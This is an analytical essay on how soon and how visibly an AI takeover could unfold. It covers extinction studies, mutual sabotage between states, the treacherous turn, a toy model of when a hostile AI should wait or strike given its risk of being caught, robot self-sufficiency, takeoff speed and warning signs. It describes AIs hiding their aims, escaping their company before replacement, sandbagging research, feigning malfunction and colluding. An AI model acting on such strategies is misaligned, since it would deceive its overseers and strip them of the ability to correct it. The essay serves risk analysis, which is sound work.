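Taking control requires much less than causing extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes a study of whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change.

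The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched every one of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Disease was a plausible threat, but an AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. Ordinary carbon dioxide emissions would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but industrial production of far stronger greenhouse gases could.

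According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to get human help and hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep operating as society collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps by accident, but that carrying out the plan would be immensely difficult.

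The study is reassuring about sudden extinction and much less so about takeover. An AI that killed half of humanity and ruled the rest would not meet Vermeer's test for extinction, and neither would one that took over and killed nobody. The last of the four requirements is more relevant to timing because, as AI Impacts argued against a sudden strike, an AI that still depends on people would endanger itself by losing them.

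### Whether fighting would pay

Some critics doubt that an AI able to defeat humanity would try to. War destroys resources and may fail, so an AI might get more of what it wants by trading and obeying the law. It would also gain little by defeating people who were too weak to threaten it. One critic put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at roughly 10 per cent, partly because competing AIs would make it hard for any one to dominate.

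A simple comparison shows what the argument needs. Let *s* be the share of the world's resources that the AI could get peacefully. Let *p* be its chance of winning a war, and *c* the share of resources that the war would destroy. If it gets nothing when it loses and is indifferent to risk, fighting pays when

*p*(1 − *c*) > *s*.

If a war would destroy half of everything, an AI that could get 10 per cent peacefully should fight if its chance of winning is above 20 per cent. An AI that could get 60 per cent peacefully should never fight, because even certain victory would leave it with only 50 per cent.

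People who expect conflict think *c* would be tiny, because an AI that could go on to use the solar system's resources would lose little by damaging one planet. They also think that people remain a threat as long as they can build another AI with different aims, and that an AI with a temporary advantage might have to use it quickly. The share an AI got peacefully would be only as safe as the laws protecting it, and governments with stronger armies have often seized other people's property. The critics propose giving AIs legal rights, so that cooperation is worth more to them. That could work if governments did it early enough, but forecasters cannot assume they will.

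### Rivals who act first

A project approaching dominance might never achieve it, because other countries would have a reason to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. When a country seems close to superintelligence, its rivals fear domination if it seems able to control the AI, and the AI itself if it seems likely to lose control. They would rather sabotage the project than wait, and a country that expects sabotage may decide not to attempt it.

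Hendrycks and colleagues describe escalating responses, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and wider conflict. They argue that this form of deterrence already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and very hard to defend. Building them underground would take three to five times as long, and rivals could interfere during construction.

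If they are right, people would have more warning than in most takeover stories. Governments would be watching for signs of a decisive lead, and a serious attempt to gain one would cause an international crisis while the attempt could still fail. But the public might not see the early stages. Training an AI is unpredictable enough that a saboteur could pass off damage as an ordinary technical failure, and both sides might be unwilling to admit what had happened.

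The deterrent also depends on rivals noticing in time. Satellites can reveal a new data centre, but not a software breakthrough inside an existing one. If the decisive phase lasts two months, a government that needs three months to confirm it and agree on a response will be too late. Sabotage can also fail. In AI 2027, US attacks on the Chinese project do little serious damage because China has already moved much of its computing power to a protected site.

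A world of mutual sabotage might be dangerous even if it slowed AI down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers this future among several others and judges the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in all but one, in which countries build the means to halt dangerous AI work and agree to use them.

For rival governments, the point of no return would be the last date on which they could disable the leading country's AI project. If the leader moved its data centres out of their reach, that date would come sooner, possibly before its AI was dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want countries to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit defences against each other's missiles.

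## How long an AI in a winning position would wait

An AI that could take over does not have to do so right away. It may benefit from waiting if it is still getting stronger, but waiting is risky if people might discover its aims. How it weighs these considerations affects how long people have to stop it, and how long the harm takes to appear once they can't.

### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the basic pattern the *treacherous turn*, in which a weak AI cooperates, and cooperates more as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to strike "without warning or provocation" (quoted in *Scheming AIs*, 2023).

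If an AI's aims conflict with people's, it gains nothing by revealing them while people can still retrain it or switch it off. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares such an AI to King Lear's two elder daughters, who professed boundless love for their father while he was dividing his kingdom and had no reason to pretend once he had given it away. A friendly AI and a hostile one would both behave well while they were weak, so good behaviour then is poor evidence of which kind people have built.

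*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) adds that waiting makes sense only if the AI expects the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because it can remove the threat itself. But the AI could be wrong about this, and if it mistakenly thought its chance had come, it would act too soon and give people a warning.

A treacherous turn can happen without a period of pretence. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money until it is intelligent enough to realise that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If people can no longer stop it by then, it acts as soon as it has the idea, and there was no earlier plot for anyone to discover. If they can still stop it, it hides the idea and waits.

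There is little direct evidence about how readily such behaviour develops. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an experiment by the evaluation team of TrojAI, a research programme on hidden behaviour in AI. The team rewarded simple learning systems for a treacherous turn, but none developed one in ordinary training. Because the systems were so simple, this is weak evidence about an AI that can plan.

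### A model of the wait

A small model makes the trade-off precise. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

Suppose that an AI acting openly at time *t* succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−*t*/τ). This starts at zero and rises towards certainty. The build-up time, τ, is how long the AI needs to reach a 63 per cent chance. Suppose also that people have a constant risk *h* per month of finding and stopping it first, so it is still free at time *t* with probability e^(−*ht*). Its overall chance of success is

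(1 − e^(−*t*/τ)) × e^(−*ht*),

which is highest when

*t* = τ ln(1 + 1/(*h*τ)).

The AI's chances are best if it waits as long as another month of preparation would improve them by more than that month's risk of discovery would reduce them, and acts once the risk outweighs the gain.

| Build-up time τ | Monthly risk *h* | Best time to act | Chance people stop it first | Chance the open move succeeds if it comes |
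|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.10 | 7 months | 52% | 45% |
| 12 months | 0.01 | 27 months | 24% | 89% |
| 1 month | 0.10 | 2.4 months | 21% | 91% |
| 1 month | 0.01 | 4.6 months | 5% | 99% |

In the first row, close monitoring lets people catch the AI about half the time. Otherwise, the AI has to act when it is more likely to lose than to win. Monitoring helps much less in the third row, because an AI that prepares in weeks is usually ready before anyone catches it.

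Lower risk lengthens the wait, but only slowly. If the risk is already small, making it ten times smaller adds about 2.3τ, or 28 months when τ is a year. Even at a risk of one in 10,000 per month, the AI would act within seven years.

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) analyses a similar choice, in which a government knows of a secret flaw in an enemy's computers and has to decide when to exploit it. The answer depends largely on *persistence*, the probability that an unused flaw will still work a year later. In one example, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year. If persistence is 10 per cent, the government should use the flaw whatever the roll, but if persistence is 100 per cent, it should wait for a four or higher. Axelrod and Iliev think this explains the timing of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet relied on four undisclosed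 flaws and would probably not have remained usable for long, so its makers had reason to use it soon.

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, a government waits to attack until the stakes are higher, and if the stakes never changed, it should attack immediately. An AI planning a takeover would have a different reason to wait, which is that its own strength is growing. In the model, waiting also makes more sense when using a weapon once is likely to prevent its reuse, which would be true of most takeover attempts.

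The waiting model's least realistic assumption is that the risk *h* stays constant. If people trust the AI more every month, *h* falls and the AI should wait longer than the formula gives for today's risk. If its preparations become harder to hide, *h* rises and it should act sooner.

### Waiting before and after commitment

The waits in the table come before commitment, so they are not lags. People can still stop the AI throughout those months, and a 27-month wait gives them that long to discover its plan. Commitment comes only when the AI makes an open move that succeeds, and the harm follows almost at once. On one reading, this happens in the story of Sable, where the epidemic is both the first unmistakable harm and the moment when people lose their last chance to stop the AI.

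If people can no longer stop the AI, commitment has already happened and the whole wait is lag. With *h* close to zero, the AI has little reason to hurry and might leave people comfortable for years. An observer could see the same two peaceful years whether or not people could still stop the AI.

AI 2027's race ending contains both kinds of waiting. Agent-5 waits for the risk of being unplugged to fall. Its successor faces almost no such risk but still waits until 2030. The AI Futures Project explains that the successor cares a great deal about succeeding reliably and can still improve its odds by gathering more power.

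If the AI were certain to win and lost nothing by waiting, it would have no reason to act on one date rather than another. Its timing must therefore depend on something it still needs or a danger it still faces.

### Lifland and Filan on the two-year delay

In an interview released in August 2026, AXRP host Daniel Filan asked Lifland why a superintelligence would need two more years to take over.

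Lifland answered by asking what the AI would lose by waiting. The largest danger might be that people would take back control, but the AI would know this was extremely unlikely. Some people argue that it would still hurry because a few galaxies move permanently out of reach each year as the universe expands, but Lifland thought this was too small a fraction of the available resources to matter. The risk of a solar flare or an asteroid might be a better reason to hurry, though it is hard to say which freak events would be most likely.

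The AI waits because it first needs to be able to survive without people. Lifland conceded that it might be slightly odd for an AI to be sure that people won't turn against it but not yet sure that it can do without them.

Filan argued more generally that until late 2027, events in the story move as fast as AI gets smarter, which is very fast. If the AI then waits years, "some other timescale" must determine when it acts, probably the time it takes to build physical things. Lifland agreed that this was the basic logic.

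So τ depends partly on industry. An AI that relies on persuasion might need weeks to build up, but one that intends to get rid of people has to replace the work they do.

### When AI could do without people

In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines a *self-sufficient* AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into chips and replace whatever wears out. In January 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

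Other forecasts are much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, where Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee compare their views, Lee gives a median of 50 years until AI is self-sufficient. He puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at below 10 per cent, and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even after it works. Six years earlier, Lee wrote about a small delivery robot that seemed ready to appear on pavements everywhere, but it still hasn't. Human hands have touch sensors and fine control that robots lack, and a robot whose elbow motor fails every week isn't worth buying. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a good prototype and hundreds of millions of cheap, durable robots.

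Much of the knowledge needed to make chips is also missing from textbooks. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. If so, better AI would make them useful quite quickly. AI companies badly need more chips, so they have a strong incentive to train AI in the skills of chip workers. A more capable AI could also learn an unfamiliar job by trial and error. Or it might avoid ordinary robots by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks these machines could take decades to develop.

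The delivery robot's maker had thin profits and no government funding, so the robot is weak evidence about a superintelligence with a government's money behind it. Lee's point about chip workers is stronger, because an AI could learn their skills only from them or from experiments, and experiments in a chip factory take time however fast the AI thinks.

If Lee is right, extinction could come a very long time after a takeover, but other harms could come much sooner. Cotra points out that AIs might take over and keep control while still depending on people for important physical work. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever manual work the AI tells them to. Lee thinks this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though it would take tens of millions of people. An AI that depended on these workers couldn't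 safely kill everyone, but it could still kill or coerce a great many people.

The number of people an AI needs therefore matters more than when that number reaches zero. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. If a few thousand were enough, willing or coerced helpers could keep an AI running.

An AI's dependence on people also gives them some power. If tens of millions of workers keep its power stations and factories going, they could stop the AI by refusing to work, so in principle commitment hasn't happened yet. But they would have to recognize the need to refuse, and agree to do it, while the same AI was advising their governments and employers.

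An AI might also act before it is fully self-sufficient. According to AI Impacts, the specialised chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, so an AI that could keep the electricity on might have that long to learn to make new ones. AI Impacts argues that relying on untested skills would be a reckless gamble, and that people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than one lying about its aims. One reader replied that an AI trying hard to solve these problems would find partial workarounds for many of them.

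In AI 2027, the practice takes place in full view, because governments and investors want the weapons and profits that automated factories bring.

### How fast robots could build robots

The AI Futures Project bases its claim that a robot economy could double in a year or less mainly on comparisons. A car factory makes its own weight in cars in under a year, and some plants and insects double in weeks. Readers of Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* disagreed about what the biological comparison shows. One objected to treating nature's doubling times as a limit on speed, since nothing pushed evolution toward the fastest possible design. Neither comparison shows how long the first robot factories would take to build.

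In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) makes a more careful estimate from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Building more factories is of limited use today because there aren't enough workers to staff them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If robots did the work, the economy could turn nearly all its output into more robots and factories. Binder calculates that the economy could then double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half the output, the economy would double every 20 months.

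That speed assumes an economy that is already automated. Binder finds that, starting from today's economy, total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. These estimates assume that AI can do all human cognitive work but that there is no new technology, so a superintelligence might grow the economy faster.

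Binder argues that production could grow greatly even if some tasks resisted automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that the freed workers can get to where the work is. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile, which needs somebody on site. Even if Binder is right about growth, an AI that needs people for one task in 20 is not self-sufficient, so the robot economy could become enormous years before an AI could safely do without its last human workers.

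Regulation could also slow the process, but Binder doubts that regulation would halt it, because the machines could be built almost anywhere and any country that refused them would fall behind one that accepted them.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, looked at actual factories and parts. It estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most of the robots were for research and marketing. Output of industrial robot arms, a mature product, was doubling only every eight years. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The supply of precision gears for robot joints would currently limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

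Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. In AI 2027, production reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, by December 2028. That is more after one year than they consider plausible after three, though not all of the scenario's robots need to be humanoid. The world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners.

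Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion, and they largely leave out robots building robots. Their figures are therefore a better guide to the first few years than to later ones, but those first years can make up much of the wait. Suppose an AI needs 30 million robots, and factories are making 5 million a year by the end of 2030. Making the 30 million would then take about 2.4 years if the production rate doubled every year, or about 1.6 years if it doubled every six months. The faster growth saves only about nine months, compared with the three years already spent getting production started.

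### Reasons to act early

An AI with rivals might be unable to wait for robots. In the earlier model, a build-up time of 12 months and a 1 per cent monthly risk that people stop the AI gave a wait of 27 months. Adding a 5 per cent monthly risk that another AI takes over first reduces the best wait to about 10 months. Unlike the risk from people, the risk from rivals can remain after people have lost control, so competition between AIs could shorten the lag between losing control and visible harm.

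The AIs in AI 2027 remove this pressure by making a deal. Early in 2028, the Chinese system recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same, and the two agree to support each other against people. Lifland thinks several AIs with hostile aims would probably manage to cooperate, but says it depends on how similar their goals are.

Replacement may be a more pressing danger, because AI companies regularly retire their models. Suppose the AI in the same example expects its developer to replace it in three months with a model that doesn't share its aims. It has only about a 21 per cent chance of success if it acts just before then, and none if it waits any longer. Lifland suggested in the interview that this might be the strongest case for an AI to escape from its company early. Otherwise it would usually do better to stay, because it could gain influence over the company and then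 the government. An escaped AI would have far fewer chips than its competitors, and people might notice it and unite against it.

Agent-4 avoids the dilemma by designing its own successor, and it holds back some research to gain time to give that successor the right aims. If AIs found alignment as hard as people do, they would have to act sooner, while they were weaker and more likely to fail. But an AI might not mind being replaced. Bostrom describes one that lets people shut it down because it expects its successor to have similar goals. It might first malfunction in a way that gives them false confidence in the next version.

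Imminent discovery could also make an AI act before it was self-sufficient. If it expected people to shut it down or change its goals within days, it might prefer a small chance of rebuilding industry after an attack to no chance at all. Its need for human workers would then do little to protect people. Such an attack could kill an enormous number of people and still fail, because the AI would lose power along with everyone else.

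## Whether continuous progress would give visible warning

A takeover attempt that came too early and failed would alert people. Researchers who expect AI to improve gradually often hope for such warnings, because weaker systems would come first and their failures would be smaller. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that gradual progress might be the safest course, even if it begins soon. That depends partly on whether people would recognise the warnings in time, which gradual progress doesn't guarantee.

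### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

In 2018, Christiano made the best-known case for a slow takeoff. He argued that a slightly worse version of an AI that transforms the world would be easier to build and have almost as much impact. Somebody would therefore build the worse version first, and the world would already have changed a great deal when the better one arrived. On the opposing view, the world looks much as it did in 2018 until one project is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

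According to AI Impacts, Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first single year in which output doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows by 2.8 per cent a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, almost seven times as much. Christiano thought that AI that could produce growth of 50 per cent a year would come years, rather than months or decades, before AI that could produce 100 per cent. By Bostrom's definitions, that would be a moderate takeoff rather than a slow one, though still slower than one that takes days.

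The economy could fail this test even if AI progressed steadily. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. Suppose the AI part starts at a thousandth of the size of the rest and grows fivefold every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent. Total output then grows by 3.4, 4.9, 12, 44 and 145 per cent in successive years. It rises by about 75 per cent over the first four years and more than doubles in the fifth, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though the AI part grew at a constant rate. A government watching total output would see nothing remarkable for the first two years.

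Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. A fairly small change in brains produced a species that could build a civilisation, so a small improvement in AI might have an equally large effect. If the history of life were compressed into 65 years, the age of AI research in 2021, the two million years since *Homo erectus* appeared would take less than two weeks. Christiano replied that evolution never selected for the ability to do science, so chimpanzees were under no pressure to become somewhat good at it, whereas AI developers try to make every version as useful as they can. That is a good reason to expect useful precursors to transformative AI, but we can't infer from it how far in advance they would appear.

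### How often technology has jumped

AI Impacts searched history for sudden jumps in technology. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 37 trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the power of explosives. The researchers extrapolated earlier progress in each trend and calculated how many years of that progress a single event had added. They called a jump *robust* if it clearly departed from any plausible extrapolation.

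| Type of jump | Number of events |
|---|---|
| Robust, more than 100 years of progress at once | 10 |
| Robust, 10 to 100 years | 5 |
| At least 10 years, but from an unclear earlier trend | 48 |

Big jumps are therefore unusual, but this evidence can't rule one out for AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the study's main page, lists jumps of at least ten years in 20 of 38 trends. That share probably overstates how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for cases where progress might have been discontinuous. Grace also warns that much of the data is unreliable and that the method involves many judgements. For example, the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was accelerating towards a limit.

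Nuclear weapons are the most worrying precedent. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They relied on enormous spending and a newly discovered physical process, a chain reaction that needs a minimum amount of material. Christiano accepts them as the biggest exception to the usual pattern of continuous progress, but doesn't think the arguments for a jump in AI are nearly as strong.

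Aircraft produced a different kind of jump in the record for crossing the Atlantic. They had been getting gradually faster for 16 years, and their range had also grown gradually, but until 1919 none could cross the ocean without stopping. The first one that could was about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record jumped as soon as the range was sufficient. Intercontinental missiles later produced a similar jump, and Grace thinks people could have predicted it by watching the trend in rocket speeds.

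AI could also improve gradually at every skill needed for a takeover and still become able to carry one out quite suddenly, once its last missing skill was good enough. Anyone who knew which skills mattered could see this coming. But while we know the distance across the Atlantic, nobody knows what level an AI would have to reach.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated these questions in 2021. Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing at around 5 per cent a year until everybody died within seconds, so people might never live to see output double in a single year. He didn't deny that precursors would exist. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, its builders had a reactor that almost did, but it produced very little power.

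Chain reactions show why a precursor can be a poor warning. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, almost none are left after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. Someone who measured only the number of neutrons in the first reactor would see nothing alarming, and would need to know the factor to see that the reactor was within a tenth of a per cent of the threshold. The software feedback loop presents the same problem if *r* is close to 1, and researchers can't yet measure *r* well enough to tell how near the threshold it is.

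Christiano wanted to settle the matter with bets. He argued that if Yudkowsky was right that trends often break, Yudkowsky should be able to make better predictions about ordinary events before any takeoff. Yudkowsky thought trends might continue or break, and that he usually couldn't predict which. Both expected to extrapolate straight lines in the near term, so they had little to bet on.

They did disagree about whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance at 4 per cent and Yudkowsky at at least 16. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that a Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, with 35 points out of 42.

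Yudkowsky had given the event at least four times the probability that Christiano did. Someone who had thought the two equally reliable on such questions should now think it about 80 per cent likely that Yudkowsky's model was the better one. This counts in his favour, but it comes from a single question about mathematics. Christiano had also said that a gold medal could come well before AI had large economic effects, and he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Their main disagreement, over whether economic output would double in four years before it doubled in one, is unresolved because neither has happened.

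### From gradual progress to a useful warning

Gradual progress helps people avoid a takeover only if four further things are true:

1. Weaker AI systems misbehave before stronger ones can take over.
2. People who could respond see the failures.
3. They understand what caused them.
4. They act before commitment.

In the essay on economic growth discussed earlier, Kokotajlo treats warning shots as a separate question from the speed of growth. He would define a slow takeoff by the conditions just before the first potential point of no return: whether there have been smaller failures to learn from, whether people are alarmed, whether the AIs differ from one another, whether several projects are competing, and whether the world has already become strange. A takeoff could meet only some of these conditions. One reader suggested adding foreseeability, meaning that nobody builds an AI with a dangerous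 ability while most influential people think that ability is at least a year away.

AI companies' own reports in 2026 showed that weaker systems do misbehave. But most early failures could come from incompetence or carelessness, and people can learn little from them about a capable AI with hostile aims. Such an AI would behave well while people could still retrain it, so there might be fewer visible failures as the danger grows.

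Some participants in the 2021 debate also doubted that smooth trends in measurements would predict dangerous abilities. Language models had become steadily better at predicting text, yet hardly anyone had forecast when they would become able to learn new tasks from a few examples. The ability to escape from a company's computers might appear in the same way. Others replied that performance on most individual tasks also improves fairly smoothly, and that researchers can study how it relates to text prediction. Both sides could be right about different abilities, but a safety team needs to know which is right about the ability to escape.

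Failures may also happen where few people can see them. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, rival superpowers keep most of their best AI research secret. Even without secrecy, outsiders can learn of failures late if companies use models internally before releasing them. If a company uses each model internally for six months and produces a new one every six months, outsiders discover a model's faults just as the company starts using its successor.

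People who see a failure might draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, engineers might fix the AI's behaviour without changing the aims behind it. Kokotajlo points out that an AI produced by a defective safety method would only have to agree with the many respected people who already said the method worked, rather than win a difficult argument.

The response to a warning may not be proportional to its size. In 1999 an EgyptAir flight crashed into the Atlantic, killing 217 people, and American investigators attributed the crash to a co-pilot's actions. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000. One participant in the debate observed that the response to the crash was far less than a tenth of the response to the attacks. A moderate AI accident could likewise change very little, or it could provoke a much stronger reaction than its damage would justify if people were already worried.

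Gradual progress could at least give people several chances to act. Suppose that each of the four conditions has an 80 per cent chance of holding for a given incident. The incident then has a 41 per cent chance of leading to adequate action, and there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one of three independent incidents does so. But the incidents wouldn't be independent if the same secrecy or mistaken theory made people miss all three.

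### Economic growth as an alarm

Christiano uses world output in his test partly because people already measure it, and because he considers it a good indicator of other effects of AI, including military ones. Kokotajlo objects that the point of no return might come before growth accelerates to about 9 per cent a year.

Several of his scenarios don't need a large economic effect. An AI might not even need political or military power at first, because the opposition to a hostile AI in 2020 was mainly a small group of researchers, and persuading officials to keep ignoring them would be much easier than transforming the economy. AI research tools might also improve so quickly that a dangerous system arrived while companies were still turning earlier systems into products.

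A reader added that new technologies can reduce output at first. Economists have found that steam engines, electric motors and computers all required costly reorganisation, so growth might slow just as AI became powerful.

Christiano was not convinced. According to Kokotajlo's later comment on the essay, Christiano expected AI products to take much less time to develop than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy them and speed up growth in the months or years before much better systems existed. This is plausible for software sold over the internet but less so for factories and hospitals, which account for a great deal of output.

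Kokotajlo gives no probabilities for the individual scenarios, and he accepts that the point of no return could instead come years after growth accelerates. His list shows that growth is an unreliable warning sign, but not how often it would fail. Although growth of 9 per cent would be strong evidence that AI had become powerful, growth of 3 per cent would be only weak evidence that people could still stop it.

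### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society through people and organisations that took time to adopt them. They argue that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

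In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. In their example, AI might find promising drugs much faster, but patients would still have to wait for clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and his colleagues think such delays can be shortened, and want institutions to find ways of testing drugs faster.

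If an AI can gain power only through widespread adoption, a takeover would be slow and people would have many chances to refuse. Hospitals, banks and armies would each have to give it authority, and most would want evidence that it was safe. Before committing, people would have years to watch what AI did with the authority it already had.

The best reply to this view is that a takeover might not need widespread adoption. The first organisation to adopt an AI is usually the company that built it, which needs no one else's permission to use it for research. A government could start consulting the same system within months, while hospitals were still testing older ones. In AI 2027, people lose control through one company and a few hundred officials, long before robots are common. Critics can fairly object that officials may be harder to win over than they are in that scenario, but slow adoption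 by hospitals is not evidence about how officials would behave.

Slow adoption could even remove a warning. Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep AI out of much of the economy until it is powerful enough to get around the rules. He notes that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy takes up most of the remaining time. If AI is improving quickly inside companies while the public sees little change, more effective barriers will make economic statistics a less reliable measure of the danger.

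People also disagree about what AI can do. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easy-to-check tasks and on open-ended ones. They asked AI agents to carry out open-ended research and write papers, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. Unless AI gets better at such work, it probably won't be able to run the software feedback loop by itself. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with new models to get early warning if they are wrong. Such a test would be a more useful alarm than economic growth, since it measures something much closer to the cause of a fast takeoff.

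*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published in 2026, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. Kapoor and colleagues also want to make society more resilient to failures that nobody foresaw, an approach that doesn't depend on predicting AI correctly.

### A steady trend that surprised most forecasters

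Recent forecasts provide a test of whether people notice gradual progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public were among those who underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and someone who assumed that their six-month predictions would take 6 to 18 months would have done quite well.

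| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
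| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026, with hundreds of other important open problems solved by October |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's. He also cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project's blog that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in AI 2027, which he calls an especially aggressive scenario.

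Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. Forecasters were also close on tests of programming and AI research. Their largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where AI scored 20 percentage points higher than they expected. An error on one test could easily be a coincidence, but hacking is among the abilities that would matter most in a takeover.

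Todd attributes many of his errors to underestimating a trend that was already visible. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress followed the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. So progress can be fairly steady and still surprise most observers. This makes it less likely that gradual improvement alone would alert people, because those who think a danger is decades away have little reason to prepare for it now.

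Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on output or employment by now. Abilities that experts had placed decades away arrived without much change in the economic statistics, as we would expect from Kokotajlo's argument. But humans haven't lost control of the world to AI in the meantime, so this supports only the part of his argument about growth.

Todd's results are evidence about how fast AI improves, and only indirectly about the lag between loss of control and visible harm. Suppose a forecaster responds to them by moving the expected loss of control from 2034 to 2030, and the first unmistakable harm from 2036 to 2032. People then have four fewer years to prevent a takeover, but the lag is still two years. To change that estimate, the forecaster would need evidence about something else, such as how soon AI could operate without people.

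## Whether many competing AIs would make the loss of control slow and visible

In most takeover scenarios, one AI is far ahead of its competitors. If several AIs had comparable power, one that tried to take over would have to defeat the others as well as people. It would also have to hide its preparations from the other AIs, which might be much better than people at noticing them. People might then lose control slowly enough to see it happening and stop it.

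### AIs that watch one another

AI monitors are useful only if they don't side with the AI they monitor. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026) gives a reason to think today's models wouldn't. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, says that current models cheat, misread instructions and overstep limits, but that these failures nearly always relate to the task, and that the models don't secretly pursue unrelated goals. A model told to write code and a model told to check it would therefore share no hidden goal, and people could catch more failures by adding monitors or by using monitors stronger than the AI they watch.

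Barak accepts that more capable models might start scheming, and that testing for it will get harder as models become more aware of their situation. The argument is therefore weaker for the hostile AIs in the takeover scenarios than for systems like today's.

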